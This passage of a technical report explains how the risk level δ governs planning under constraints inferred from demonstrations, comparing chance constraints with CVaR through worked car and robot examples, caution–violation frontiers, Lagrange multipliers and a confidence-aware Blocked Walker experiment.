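# Choosing the risk level when an agent plans around constraints it has inferred

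## What does the risk level control when the constraints are inferred?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns which behaviour earns the most reward. Many tasks also have rules about how the agent may earn it, but often nobody has written those rules down in full, so researchers let the agent infer them from recordings of people who already follow them. Because the recordings are finite, the agent ends up with several candidate rules and a degree of belief in each. Whoever deploys the agent then chooses the risk level, δ, which sets how much of that belief the agent may disregard when it plans. A small δ makes the agent respect nearly every candidate rule, while a large δ lets it respect only the likelier ones and risk breaking the rest.

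The running example is a car that learns how closely it may follow the vehicle ahead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar case, in which the right distance during a highway merge depends on speed, congestion and weather, so it can't be fixed in advance. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) applies its method to real highway driving, and *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes highway tests with limits on speed and distance.

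### From rewards to inferred constraints

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the car's speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead), a set of actions (accelerate, brake), a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward r for each step, here progress towards the destination. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns actions to states, and the best policy maximises the expected total E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. If progress is the only reward, the best policy tailgates whenever tailgating saves time.

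A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c for each step and a cost budget ε. The agent still maximises reward, but only over policies that satisfy

E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε.

Suppose the cost is 1 for every second the car spends too close. If ε = 0, the constraint is hard and the car may never come too close. If ε is above zero, the constraint is soft, so the average cost over many trips must stay within ε, but a single trip may exceed it.

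Inverse constrained reinforcement learning reverses this problem. It takes the reward as known and searches for the constraint under which the experts' behaviour would be optimal. Most algorithms alternate between two steps. The first step computes the best policy under the current constraint. There is no constraint at the start, so the car tailgates. The second step compares that policy with the recordings and tightens the constraint on whatever the policy does and the human drivers do not, such as keeping very short gaps. The loop stops when the car's driving matches the drivers'. The drivers could have arrived sooner by driving closer, and the known reward does not explain why they held back, so their restraint is evidence of a constraint.

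Inferring constraints relies heavily on the assumption that the reward is known. Gaurav and colleagues point out that an observer can hardly tell whether a driver is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both. Learning a penalty and adding it to the reward would avoid the question, but penalties carry over to new situations differently from constraints. Liu and colleagues show this with two routes. Suppose the short route earns 10 and the detour 9, and the experts always take the detour. Either a penalty of 2 on the short route or a rule forbidding it would explain their choice. If the detour's reward then drops to 7, an agent with the penalty takes the short route, which still earns 8 after the penalty, whereas an agent with the rule stays on the detour.

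### Why the learner ends up with a posterior

Demonstrations give evidence of a constraint only where obeying it forces the expert to take a worse path. If the shortest path never goes near a region, the demonstrations look the same whether or not that region is off limits. Liu and colleagues therefore call the inference problem ill-posed, and they illustrate this with one demonstration that three different forbidden regions explain equally well. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, still list having few guarantees of accurate recovery among the weaknesses of constraint inference methods.

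Instead of choosing one candidate, a learner can keep them all with a probability attached to each. This is the posterior, and Bayes' rule supplies it: the probability of constraint C given demonstrations D is proportional to P(D | C) · P(C), where P(C) is the prior, the belief held before seeing the data. For P(D | C), a common model supposes that experts choose among the trajectories that C permits, with higher-reward trajectories exponentially more likely:

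P(τ | C) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z(C) if the trajectory τ obeys C, and 0 otherwise.

Here β sets how strongly experts favour high-reward trajectories, and Z(C) sums exp(β r) over every permitted trajectory. A candidate constraint gets probability zero if any demonstration violates it. Among the remaining candidates, stricter ones score higher because they leave fewer high-reward alternatives that the experts didn't take. Maximizing this likelihood alone would forbid everything the experts never did, so methods also favour small constraints, through either the prior or an explicit penalty on size.

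Now put the car in the rain. Suppose the recordings hold many dry-road drives, which point to a minimum gap of 20 m, and a handful of wet ones in sparse traffic, where nobody had a reason to come closer than 60 m. Any wet-road minimum up to 60 m fits those drives. An invented posterior for the wet road might look like this:

| Candidate minimum gap | Probability | Probability that the true minimum is larger |
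|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25 m | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 m | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 40 m | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 60 m | 0.03 | 0 |

The simplest way to plan is to treat the most probable candidate as the truth. The car then keeps 20 m and has a 50% chance of being too close. Planning on the mean, about 25.4 m, lowers that chance to 25%. The first plan ignores the stricter rules as long as 20 m remains the most probable, so the car would keep 20 m even if the 60 m candidate were 100 m. The mean would rise in that case, but only to about 26.6 m, and planning on it sets no limit on the chance of being too close.

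Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add that the mean hardly reflects the amount of data. They describe the share of people who would judge a trajectory safe by a Beta distribution, which is standard for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta distributions with parameters (9, 1) and (90, 10) both have mean 0.9, but the second represents about ten times the evidence. With 90% probability, the true share exceeds 0.77 in the first case and about 0.86 in the second. A planner that uses this lower bound becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates, whereas one that uses the mean behaves identically in both cases.

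### Two ways to use the risk level

A chance constraint limits the probability of violation. Over the posterior it reads

P(π breaks C | D) ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.1, the car must keep a 30 m gap, the shortest in the table with at most a 10% probability that the true minimum is larger. The required gap is 40 m with δ = 0.05 and 60 m with δ = 0.

A chance constraint counts violations without weighing them. If the strictest candidate were 100 m instead of 60 m, the answer at δ = 0.1 would still be 30 m. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) addresses this by averaging over the worst δ share of cases. For a quantity X where larger is worse,

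CVaR_δ(X) = min over σ of { σ + E[max(X − σ, 0)] / δ }.

The minimising σ is where the worst δ share begins, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. In the table, the worst tenth consists of 40 m with probability 0.07 and 60 m with probability 0.03. A car that must satisfy the rule on average over that tenth therefore keeps 46 m, and replacing 60 m with 100 m would increase this distance to 58 m. At δ = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, so the car again keeps 25.4 m.

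The same δ thus produces different behaviour under the two definitions. CVaR is always at least as cautious as the chance constraint, since the average of the worst cases is at least as bad as the point where they begin. It is also easier to optimise. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) studies agents that are unsure of the reward rather than of a constraint. In that setting, optimising a policy for a quantile of the posterior, the counterpart of a chance constraint, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. CVaR is convex, and the paper optimises it with a linear program.

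### Ignorance and chance

So far the car has been unsure only of the rule. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and would shrink with more recordings. The car also cannot know whether the driver ahead is about to brake hard. That is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the world that remains however many recordings the car has studied. Chance constraints and CVaR apply to either kind with formulas that look the same, but the resulting guarantees differ a good deal.

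The car that keeps 30 m at δ = 0.1 has a nominal risk, the probability of violation according to its own model, of 10%. This is the probability that the car has the rule wrong, not the share of trips with a violation. If the true wet-road minimum is 30 m or less, the car never breaks the rule; if it is 40 m, the car breaks it on every wet trip on which it follows at that distance. If the rule were known exactly and the 10% described sudden braking instead, roughly one trip in ten would involve a violation. The difference is greater in a fleet running identical software, because an error about the rule affects all the cars at once.

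Data also affects the two kinds of risk level differently. If the car learned for certain that the minimum is 20 m, every epistemic risk level would yield the same gap, while the aleatoric risk level would still affect its behaviour. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this for agents that do not know how their environment moves from state to state. With CVaR over the posterior, the agent underestimates a policy's value by an amount proportional to one over the square root of the number of observations, so four times the data halves the underestimate.

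Existing methods differ in whether the risk level covers uncertainty about the constraint or randomness in outcomes. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues apply their setting to the inferred constraint. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also infer constraints, but they apply CVaR to the randomness of the cost along a trip and handle uncertainty about the constraint separately, by generating extra training data. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) places a CVaR limit on speed violations caused by noise in the agent's actions. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a single level to cover both randomness and uncertainty, but it concerns returns in an unknown environment and infers no constraint. A reported CVaR level is therefore ambiguous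 unless the paper also states which kind of uncertainty it covers.

### Converting between papers

Papers also use opposite conventions for reporting the risk level. Some give the share of cases that the agent protects, others give the share it averages over, and the term "confidence level" is used for both. The table converts four of these values to δ as this report uses it.

| Work | What is uncertain | Setting as printed | Risk level δ | A higher printed number means |
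|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues | The inferred constraint (epistemic) | Confidence λ = 90% | 0.1 | More caution |
| Brown and colleagues | The reward (epistemic) | CVaR at α = 0.99 | 0.01 | More caution |
| Wang and Zhou | The model of the environment (epistemic) | CVaR at α, for example 0.9 | 1 − α, here 0.1 | More caution |
| Xu and Liu | Outcomes under random dynamics (aleatoric) | CVaR(0.25) | 0.25 | Less caution |

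The last row is the easiest to misread because Xu and Liu call α a confidence level. Under their definition, the risk measure can multiply the probability of any trajectory by at most 1/α. At α = 0.25 the limit is four, so all the weight falls on the worst quarter of trajectories. Other letters also change meaning between papers. Brown and colleagues use λ for the weight on expected return, and Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues use δ for the reward a policy must reach.

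Even plain-language descriptions can get the guarantee backwards. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues illustrate 90% confidence with a following distance d such that the true safe minimum is "at-least d" 90% of the time. Read literally, this means a car following at distance d would usually be too close. The guarantee in the body of their paper is that the inferred rule is at least as strict as the true one, so the true minimum is at most d.

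### Other settings that change caution

Several numbers make a policy more or less careful, and the one most easily confused with the risk level is the cost budget ε. The budget sets how much violation is acceptable under a given rule, while the risk level sets how sure the agent must be of staying within that budget when the rule is uncertain. For example, a car could have a budget of ten seconds per trip spent too close to other vehicles and need 95% posterior probability of keeping to it. When the constraint is learned, the budget has no fixed meaning by itself, because multiplying the cost function and the budget by the same number changes nothing. Gaurav and colleagues note this, and they fix the budget and learn only the cost function. Practitioners usually set ε slightly above zero even for hard constraints, because a neural network that outputs the probability that an action is allowed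 never outputs exactly 1.

Some methods also put a weight on the risk term. Brown and colleagues maximise λ · (expected return) + (1 − λ) · CVaR, so their agent grows more cautious when α rises or λ falls. Their experiment varies λ with α fixed, which changes how much the agent prioritises the tail over average performance but not the size of the tail.

The prior matters too, and more so when demonstrations are scarce. Suppose an engineer doubles the prior weight on the 40 m and 60 m candidates and changes nothing else. After rescaling, the probability that the true minimum exceeds 30 m rises from 10% to about 18%, and the car at δ = 0.1 has to keep 40 m instead of 30 m. To attribute a change in violations to the risk level, an engineer therefore has to hold the prior, the budget, the weight and the demonstrations fixed while δ varies.

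## Why does changing the risk level trace a frontier?

Suppose an engineer holds everything else fixed and plans at δ = 0.2, then at 0.1, 0.05 and so on. Each plan has an expected reward and a nominal risk, and plotting one against the other gives the caution–violation frontier. The frontier's direction follows from a short argument about sets of policies, but its shape depends on how the planner counts violations.

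### A stricter level only removes options

Write Π(δ) for the set of policies whose nominal risk is at most δ. A policy with a nominal risk of 4% belongs to Π(0.1) and Π(0.05) but not to Π(0.03). Tightening the level can remove policies from the set but never adds one. If V*(δ) is the highest expected reward in Π(δ), then

δ₁ < δ₂ implies Π(δ₁) ⊆ Π(δ₂), and therefore V*(δ₁) ≤ V*(δ₂).

CVaR behaves the same way. The average of the worst 5% of cases is at least as bad as the average of the worst 10%, so a policy that meets a CVaR limit at δ = 0.05 also meets the same limit at δ = 0.1.

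The argument doesn't depend on what the planner is uncertain about, so it holds for uncertain constraints, uncertain rewards and random dynamics. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) applies it to random dynamics, where noise pushes the system off course. Its algorithm raises the allowed risk on selected constraints step by step. A theorem that the optimal cost falls as the allowed risk rises guarantees that each step lowers the cost.

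The argument assumes that the planner finds the best policy in each set. Reinforcement learning usually finds only a good one, so a measured curve can dip where the theoretical one can't. The argument also concerns only quantities inside the planner's model. If the posterior is wrong, the modelled reward still falls as δ falls, but the real violation rate may stay the same or even rise.

### A robot and an edge

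A robot starts at 0 and drives in a straight line towards an edge that it must not cross, such as the top of a staircase. It earns one point per metre. It has inferred the position of the edge from demonstrations, and its posterior is normal with mean 10 m and standard deviation 2 m. A policy is then a single number, the stopping point x. The robot crosses the edge if the true edge E is nearer than x, so the nominal risk is

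P(E < x) = Φ((x − 10) / 2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting this equal to δ and solving for x gives the furthest stop that the chance constraint allows:

x(δ) = 10 + 2 z(δ).

Here z(δ) is the normal quantile, the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability δ. At δ = 0.1, z(δ) is −1.28, so the robot stops 2.56 m short of the mean, at 7.44 m.

The same rule appears in work on random dynamics. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) plan for aircraft and spacecraft whose position is uncertain because of disturbances such as turbulence. They prove that keeping a normally distributed position on the right side of a boundary with probability 1 − δ is equivalent to keeping the planned position a fixed margin from it. For a standard deviation of 2 m, the margin is −2 z(δ)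 m, as in the robot's case.

Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, come closer to the robot's situation because they infer the constraint and treat the dynamics as known. Assuming each demonstration is locally optimal, they work out when the demonstrator was at the hidden boundary and which way the boundary faced there. They then fit a Gaussian process, a model that gives a normal distribution for the constraint's value at every state, and plan paths that satisfy the constraint with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee depends on the true constraint being a draw from that Gaussian process, so it too concerns nominal risk.

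A CVaR constraint moves the robot's stopping point. Let the overshoot be x − E, which is negative when the robot stops short, and require that its average over the worst δ share of the posterior be at most zero. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, give the CVaR of a normal variable as its mean plus its standard deviation times φ(z(δ)) / δ, where φ is the standard normal density. The robot therefore stops at

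x = 10 − 2 φ(z(δ)) / δ,

which is the average position of the edge in the nearest δ share of the posterior. At δ = 0.1, the nearest tenth of the possible edges lie at 6.49 m on average.

| Risk level δ | Stop under the chance constraint | Stop under the CVaR constraint | Nominal risk of the CVaR stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.00 m | 8.40 m | 21% |
| 0.1 | 7.44 m | 6.49 m | 4.0% |
| 0.01 | 5.35 m | 4.67 m | 0.4% |
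| 0.001 | 3.82 m | 3.27 m | 0.04% |

Under the chance constraint, the nominal risk equals δ. Under CVaR it is much lower than δ, so a CVaR level is not a violation rate. When the robot uses its full CVaR allowance, δ instead equals the buffered probability of exceedance, a measure used by Norton and colleagues. This is the share of outcomes, counted from the worst, whose average equals a given threshold. At δ = 0.1, such a robot has a 10% buffered probability of crossing the edge, although its ordinary probability is 4%.

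The ratio of the CVaR level to the violation probability varies. In the table it is about 2.5 at δ = 0.1 and 2.6 at δ = 0.01. By Norton and colleagues' formulas, it is e (about 2.7) for an exponential distribution and exactly 4 for a Pareto distribution with shape parameter 2, which has extreme values much more often. The violation probability falls further below the CVaR level as very large overshoots become more probable.

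In this example the two constraints trace the same frontier, because each stopping point has one reward and one nominal risk whichever constraint led to it. However, the same δ corresponds to a different point on the frontier under each constraint. At δ = 0.1, the CVaR robot earns less and violates less, but this doesn't show that either constraint is better. When the robot has more than one way to be cautious, the two constraints can also lead to different policies, because CVaR depends on how far the robot would overshoot.

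### Losing reward by counting the same risk twice

Most tasks impose a constraint at many moments, and the planner has to keep the total probability of violation below δ. Ono and colleagues give each moment its own share of the risk, and the shares add up to δ. They explain the choice of shares with a racing car that must have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. A driver who keeps the same distance from the wall everywhere wastes some of that allowance. It is better to drive close to the wall at the corner, where doing so shortens the path, and stay well clear on the straight, where driving closer would save no time.

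Adding up the shares overstates the total failure probability whenever violations at different moments tend to occur together. With random disturbances the error is usually small. Ono and colleagues estimate that if the violations are independent, a planner with a 1% limit has a true failure probability of about 0.99%. In the worst case, where N constraints all fail together, the true probability is one Nth of the limit.

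An inferred constraint can easily produce that worst case. Suppose the robot waits at its stopping point for ten time steps, and its planner divides δ = 0.1 into ten shares of 0.01. Gusts of wind would bring a new danger at each step, but the edge doesn't move, so if the robot is safe at the first step, it is safe at all ten. The planner makes it stop at 5.35 m instead of 7.44 m, losing 2.09 points, and the nominal risk is 1% instead of the 10% the engineer allowed. Chou and colleagues avoid this loss by computing the probability for the whole trajectory at once. This is possible because the Gaussian process also models how the constraint's values at different states vary together.

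*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* likewise notes that a plan's actual risk can differ from the risk allocated to it, and treats a small difference as the sign of a good solution. To compare planners, an engineer should therefore plot reward against each policy's nominal risk rather than against δ. A plot against δ would show the robot that waits at 5.35 m as running a 10% risk, although its nominal risk is only 1%.

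### When the frontier is concave

Below δ = 0.5, the robot's frontier is concave, meaning that each extra percentage point of risk gains less distance than the one before. With a limit on expected cost, the frontier is always concave if policies may randomise.

The proof describes a policy by where it spends its time. The occupation measure ρ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. For the total discounted reward, multiply each ρ(s, a) by r(s, a), add up the products and divide by 1 − γ. The total cost works the same way with c(s, a). An occupation measure is possible if no entry is negative and the time spent in each state matches the time that flows into it:

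Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′).

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. Every expression is linear in ρ, so finding the best policy within a cost budget is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this reformulation to Altman (1999). The solution gives a policy in which the probability of taking action a in state s is ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ over all actions in s, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes that the best policy may have to randomise under constraints, whereas without them some deterministic policy is always among the best.

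Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove concavity from this description. Take the best policy for a budget ε₁ and the best policy for a budget ε₂, and average their occupation measures with weights μ and 1 − μ. The set of possible occupation measures is convex, so some policy produces the average. Its cost is at most με₁ + (1 − μ)ε₂, and its reward is the same weighted average of the two rewards. The best policy for the intermediate budget must do at least as well, so

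V*(με₁ + (1 − μ)ε₂) ≥ μV*(ε₁) + (1 − μ)V*(ε₂).

A neural network can represent only some policies, and Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting error. If the network can imitate any policy to within an error e in each state, the occupation measures differ by at most e / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 the bound is 100e, so a trained policy can fall further below the theoretical curve on long tasks.

The result also holds for an inferred constraint if the planner averages the cost over the posterior, because the average of several cost functions is a cost function and the program stays linear. Ono and colleagues object that a limit on expected cost can't bound the probability of a violation.

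A chance constraint over the posterior does bound that probability, but it destroys the convexity the proof depends on. Suppose the posterior consists of ten equally likely candidate constraints and δ = 0.1. The policy must satisfy nine of them, and the planner chooses which one it may violate. A policy that violates only the first candidate is acceptable, and so is one that violates only the second, but a mixture of the two may violate both and so be unacceptable. The frontier still never falls as δ grows, but it can stay flat and then jump.

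The loss of convexity also makes planning harder. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) handles uncertain costs and transition probabilities by adding a yes-or-no variable for each possible set of parameters, which records whether the plan protects against that set. When rewards are uncertain, the corresponding problem is NP-hard in general, but the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that it can be solved efficiently if the rewards have a normal prior. This usually also requires δ < 1/2. The robot example shows why. Its curve x(δ) is concave up to δ = 0.5 and convex beyond it, where the robot drives past the mean position of the edge and seeks risk instead of avoiding it. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), which concerns uncertain dynamics, restricts its results to δ < 1/2 for a similar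 reason.

### Two routes

Two policies are enough to produce a jump in reward. Suppose a robot can take a short cut worth 10 points or a detour worth 6. According to its posterior, the rule forbids the short cut with probability 0.08 and always allows the detour. If the robot must commit to one route, it takes the detour when δ is below 0.08 and the short cut otherwise, so its reward jumps from 6 to 10 at δ = 0.08. Lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.09 therefore has no effect, while lowering it from 0.08 to 0.079 reduces the reward by 4 points.

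Randomising may remove the jump, depending on how the planner averages violations. Suppose the robot takes the short cut on a share q of its trips, so its average reward is 6 + 4q. If the planner averages violations over both the posterior and the robot's random choices, the probability of a violation on any one trip is 0.08q. At δ = 0.04 the robot can then set q = 0.5 and earn 8 points on average. Up to δ = 0.08 the reward is 6 + 50δ, a straight line from 6 to 10. This agrees with the concavity result because the limit is on an expected cost.

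A planner can instead require a policy that never breaks the rule in at least a share 1 − δ of the posterior. The rule forbids the short cut in 8% of the posterior, so any q above zero leaves only 92% free of violations. With δ = 0.04 the required share is 96%, so the robot must set q = 0. At δ = 0.08 the required share falls to 92% and the robot can take the short cut every time, so the jump remains.

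A third option combines a risk level with a budget. The planner can allow violations on up to a quarter of trips and require the policy to stay within that budget with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. This allows q = 0.25 at the stricter risk levels.

| What the planner limits | Reward at δ = 0.04 | Reward at δ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed route, forbidden with probability at most δ | 6 | 10 |
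| Mixed routes, average violation probability at most δ | 8 | 10 |
| Mixed routes, no violations in at least 1 − δ of the posterior | 6 | 10 |
| Mixed routes, violations on at most 25% of trips in at least 1 − δ of the posterior | 7 | 10 |

Replacing the chance constraint in the last row with a CVaR constraint removes the jump, but the curve still isn't concave. If the share of trips in violation, averaged over the worst δ fraction of the posterior, must be at most 25%, the reward stays at 7 up to δ = 0.08 and then rises steadily to 10 at δ = 0.32.

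Whether to average over everything or protect a share of the posterior depends on what people want to prevent. With q = 0.5, averaging gives 40 expected violations in 1,000 trips, but under a single rule the actual number will be either none or about 500. The average is therefore a fair guide for someone running many robots whose rules are independently uncertain, but not for someone running one fleet under one rule. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz average over the randomness of actions and transitions but not over uncertain parameters. They recommend this when a planner adds up results over many instances, because the randomness then largely cancels out while an error in the parameters doesn't.

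The monotonicity argument doesn't guarantee that tightening δ reduces real violations. Suppose the posterior in the two-route example is wrong, and the true rule forbids the detour and allows the short cut. At δ = 0.1 the robot takes the short cut and never violates the rule. At δ = 0.05 it takes the detour and violates the rule on every trip, although the modelled frontier is unchanged. In the edge example, tightening δ can't increase violations even with a wrong posterior, because stopping earlier is safer wherever the edge is.

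### The slope of the frontier

An engineer choosing a point on the frontier wants to know how much reward the next step towards safety will cost. For limits on expected cost, the Lagrange multiplier answers this. Instead of imposing the budget ε directly, the planner maximises

L(π, λ) = reward(π) + λ (ε − cost(π)),

which adds λ points for each unit of budget left over and subtracts λ points for each unit of overspending. (This λ is unrelated to Brown and colleagues' weight on expected return.) If λ is too low, the planner overspends, and if it is too high, the planner is more cautious than the budget requires. The value that matches the budget is the multiplier λ*.

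The multiplier is also the slope of the frontier. For any policy whose cost is within another budget ε′, the reward is at most reward(π) + λ*(ε′ − cost(π)), because the added term is not negative. That expression equals L(π, λ*) + λ*(ε′ − ε), and the largest possible value of L(π, λ*) is V*(ε) when the problem has no duality gap, meaning that the penalised problem and the original one have the same optimal value. Hence

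V*(ε′) ≤ V*(ε) + λ*(ε′ − ε).

The frontier therefore lies on or below a straight line with slope λ* that touches it at ε. Loosening the budget by one unit gains at most λ* points, and tightening it by one unit loses at least λ*. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses the multiplier this way to work out how the optimal reward changes with the budgets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the derivative, ∂V*/∂ε = λ*, and identifies it as the shadow price, the value of one more unit of a scarce resource, which here is the permitted amount of constraint violation.

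In the two-route example with averaged violations, the slope is 50 points per unit of probability, so lowering the violation probability by one percentage point means giving up half a point of reward. In the edge example, the slope under the chance constraint is 2 / φ(z(δ)). One percentage point of nominal risk corresponds to about 5 cm of distance at δ = 0.5 and about 11 cm at δ = 0.1, and the distance keeps growing as δ shrinks. The slope is the task's exchange rate between risk and reward, and whether to accept that rate is a value judgement.

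Fixing the multiplier as a penalty for violations and letting the planner choose the risk can't fully replace setting a risk level. Paternain and colleagues show that varying the penalties traces the same frontier as varying the limits on expected cost, but they add that the relationship between a given penalty and the resulting cost isn't simple. The two routes show one reason. With a penalty of w points per unit of violation probability, the short cut is worth 10 − 0.08w and the detour 6, so the robot always takes the short cut if w is below 50 and always takes the detour if w is above 50. At exactly 50 every mixture is equally good, so an engineer can select the mixture that satisfies δ = 0.04 by setting a limit but not by setting a penalty.

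Penalties miss even more of the frontier when the planner can't mix routes. If we add a third route worth 7 points that the rule forbids with probability 0.04, a planner that must commit to one route will take it at δ = 0.04, where it beats the detour by a point. No penalty will make the planner choose it. At w = 50, for example, it is worth 5 after the penalty and the other two are worth 6, and at every other penalty at least one of the others is better. The third route lies below the straight line between the short cut and the detour, and a penalty can only lead to points on or above such lines.

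The same problem appears in larger models when the planner stops averaging. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the transition probabilities are uncertain within a range and the planner prepares for the worst case. The penalised and constrained problems have different optimal values there, and the gap closes only when the range shrinks to a single known value. For CVaR over random outcomes, *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* shows that the two values match exactly when the risk measure applies to the reward at each step, provided some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare. According to the paper, earlier work applying CVaR to the total return established no such match.

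When the limit is on an average cost, the multiplier from a training algorithm therefore reliably measures how much reward the agent gains for each unit the limit is loosened. It may not do so when the limit is a chance constraint over the posterior, but an engineer can still measure this rate directly by planning at two nearby risk levels and dividing the difference in reward by the difference in nominal risk.

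## What happened when the confidence in a learned constraint was varied?

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested an agent at four levels of confidence in a constraint it had learned from demonstrations, and found that both reward and violations fell as confidence rose. Their method, confidence-aware inverse constrained reinforcement learning, gives the most direct evidence available on the caution–violation frontier for an inferred constraint. It is the only one of the eighteen algorithms in Liu and colleagues' summary table labelled "confidence-aware". However, the evidence is limited to one simulated robot, and the method learns a new constraint at each confidence level instead of applying one learned constraint more or less strictly.

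### From a confidence level to a constraint

The method scores whole trajectories using the Beta distribution introduced earlier for φ(τ), the share of people who would judge a trajectory τ safe. The distribution has two parameters, α₁ and α₂, where α₁ − 1 measures the evidence that the trajectory is allowed and α₂ − 1 measures the evidence that it is forbidden.

A neural network produces the tallies by comparing τ with each expert trajectory, using the same weights every time. Each comparison yields two numbers between 0 and 1, one for each tally. A trajectory that resembles many expert trajectories therefore has a large first tally and a narrow distribution around a high value.

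The confidence level then selects one point of the distribution. With δ = 1 − confidence, the constraint uses

φ*(τ) = the δ quantile of Beta(α₁, α₂).

At 90% confidence, this is the lower bound described earlier. The cost of a trajectory is 1 − φ*(τ), so a lower quantile gives the same trajectory a higher cost.

An invented example shows how much the level matters. If every comparison adds 0.9 to the first tally and 0.1 to the second, ten expert trajectories give Beta(10, 2) and a hundred give Beta(91, 11).

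| Confidence | δ | φ* with 10 expert trajectories | φ* with 100 expert trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% lowers φ* by 0.21 with ten expert trajectories, but by only 0.06 with a hundred. The choice of confidence level should therefore matter less with more demonstrations.

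The network starts with random weights. Training follows the usual alternation between policy and constraint, with a third step for the confidence level:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while its expected cost stays within the budget ε. The experiments use PPO-Lagrange, a standard algorithm that raises or lowers a penalty on cost until the policy keeps to its budget.
2. Adjust the network so that φ* rises on the expert trajectories and falls on trajectories that recent policies produce.
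3. Recompute φ* with the adjusted network at the chosen confidence level, and return to the first step.

(As printed, the first step caps the expected φ* itself, which would limit how safe the policy may look. The paper's own definition of cost, 1 − φ, gives the sensible reading.)

The second step maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, with φ* in the place where earlier methods put a single estimate of φ:

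Σ over expert trajectories of [ β r(τ) + log φ*(τ) − log Z ].

As before, Z adds up exp(β r(τ)) φ*(τ) over all possible trajectories. That sum can't be computed for a walking robot, so the method uses trajectories from an earlier policy to estimate how it changes, weighting each one by the ratio of its new φ* to its old one. The quantile of a Beta distribution has no closed formula, so the method reads it from a table with steps of 0.001 and estimates its slope by shifting the weights by 0.002 and measuring the change.

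### Four confidence levels in Blocked Walker

The sweep uses Blocked Walker, a task in the MuJoCo physics simulator in which a two-legged robot learns to walk and must not go further back than x = −3. Episodes last at most 1,000 time steps. The agent isn't told the constraint and learns from 150 trajectories of a computer-generated expert. The authors trained this expert with the true constraint and kept only the trajectories that obeyed it. At every step, the simulator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the robot's state. The confidence level covers only uncertainty about the constraint, but the noise can also push the robot past x = −3, so the measured violations can come from either source.

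The authors trained the agent at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% confidence, which correspond to δ = 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The violation rate, the share of trajectories that break the true rule, fell with each increase in confidence, and so did the reward. The paper presents both results as training curves without a table of final values, so it shows the direction of the trade-off, but its text gives no figure for how much reward was lost per violation avoided.

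Each result is an average over fifty runs with different random seeds. The standard error of that average is about 14% of the standard deviation between runs, so a single lucky run is unlikely to have produced the pattern. However, the paper tests for significant differences only between the method and other algorithms, not between confidence levels.

The reward results also need careful interpretation because the authors count only reward from trajectories without a violation. At low confidence more trajectories contain a violation, so the reward figure is based on a smaller, more selective set. The sweep also reports performance during training, when the agent still explores, whereas the paper's main comparisons add a test phase in which the agent only executes what it has learned.

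Only four confidence levels were tested, and only two of them, 70% and 90%, are cautious. At 30% confidence, φ* is the 70th percentile of the Beta distribution, so the planner works from an optimistic guess. This is like the robot near the edge stopping at 11.05 m, about a metre beyond its best estimate of where the edge is. The 50% level uses the median, which adds no caution. The two cautious levels can't show whether the last steps towards safety reduce reward more than the earlier ones, or whether reward drops suddenly somewhere between them. Levels such as 95% and 99%, which an engineer might want for a car, were not tested.

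### The preferred range of 70–80%

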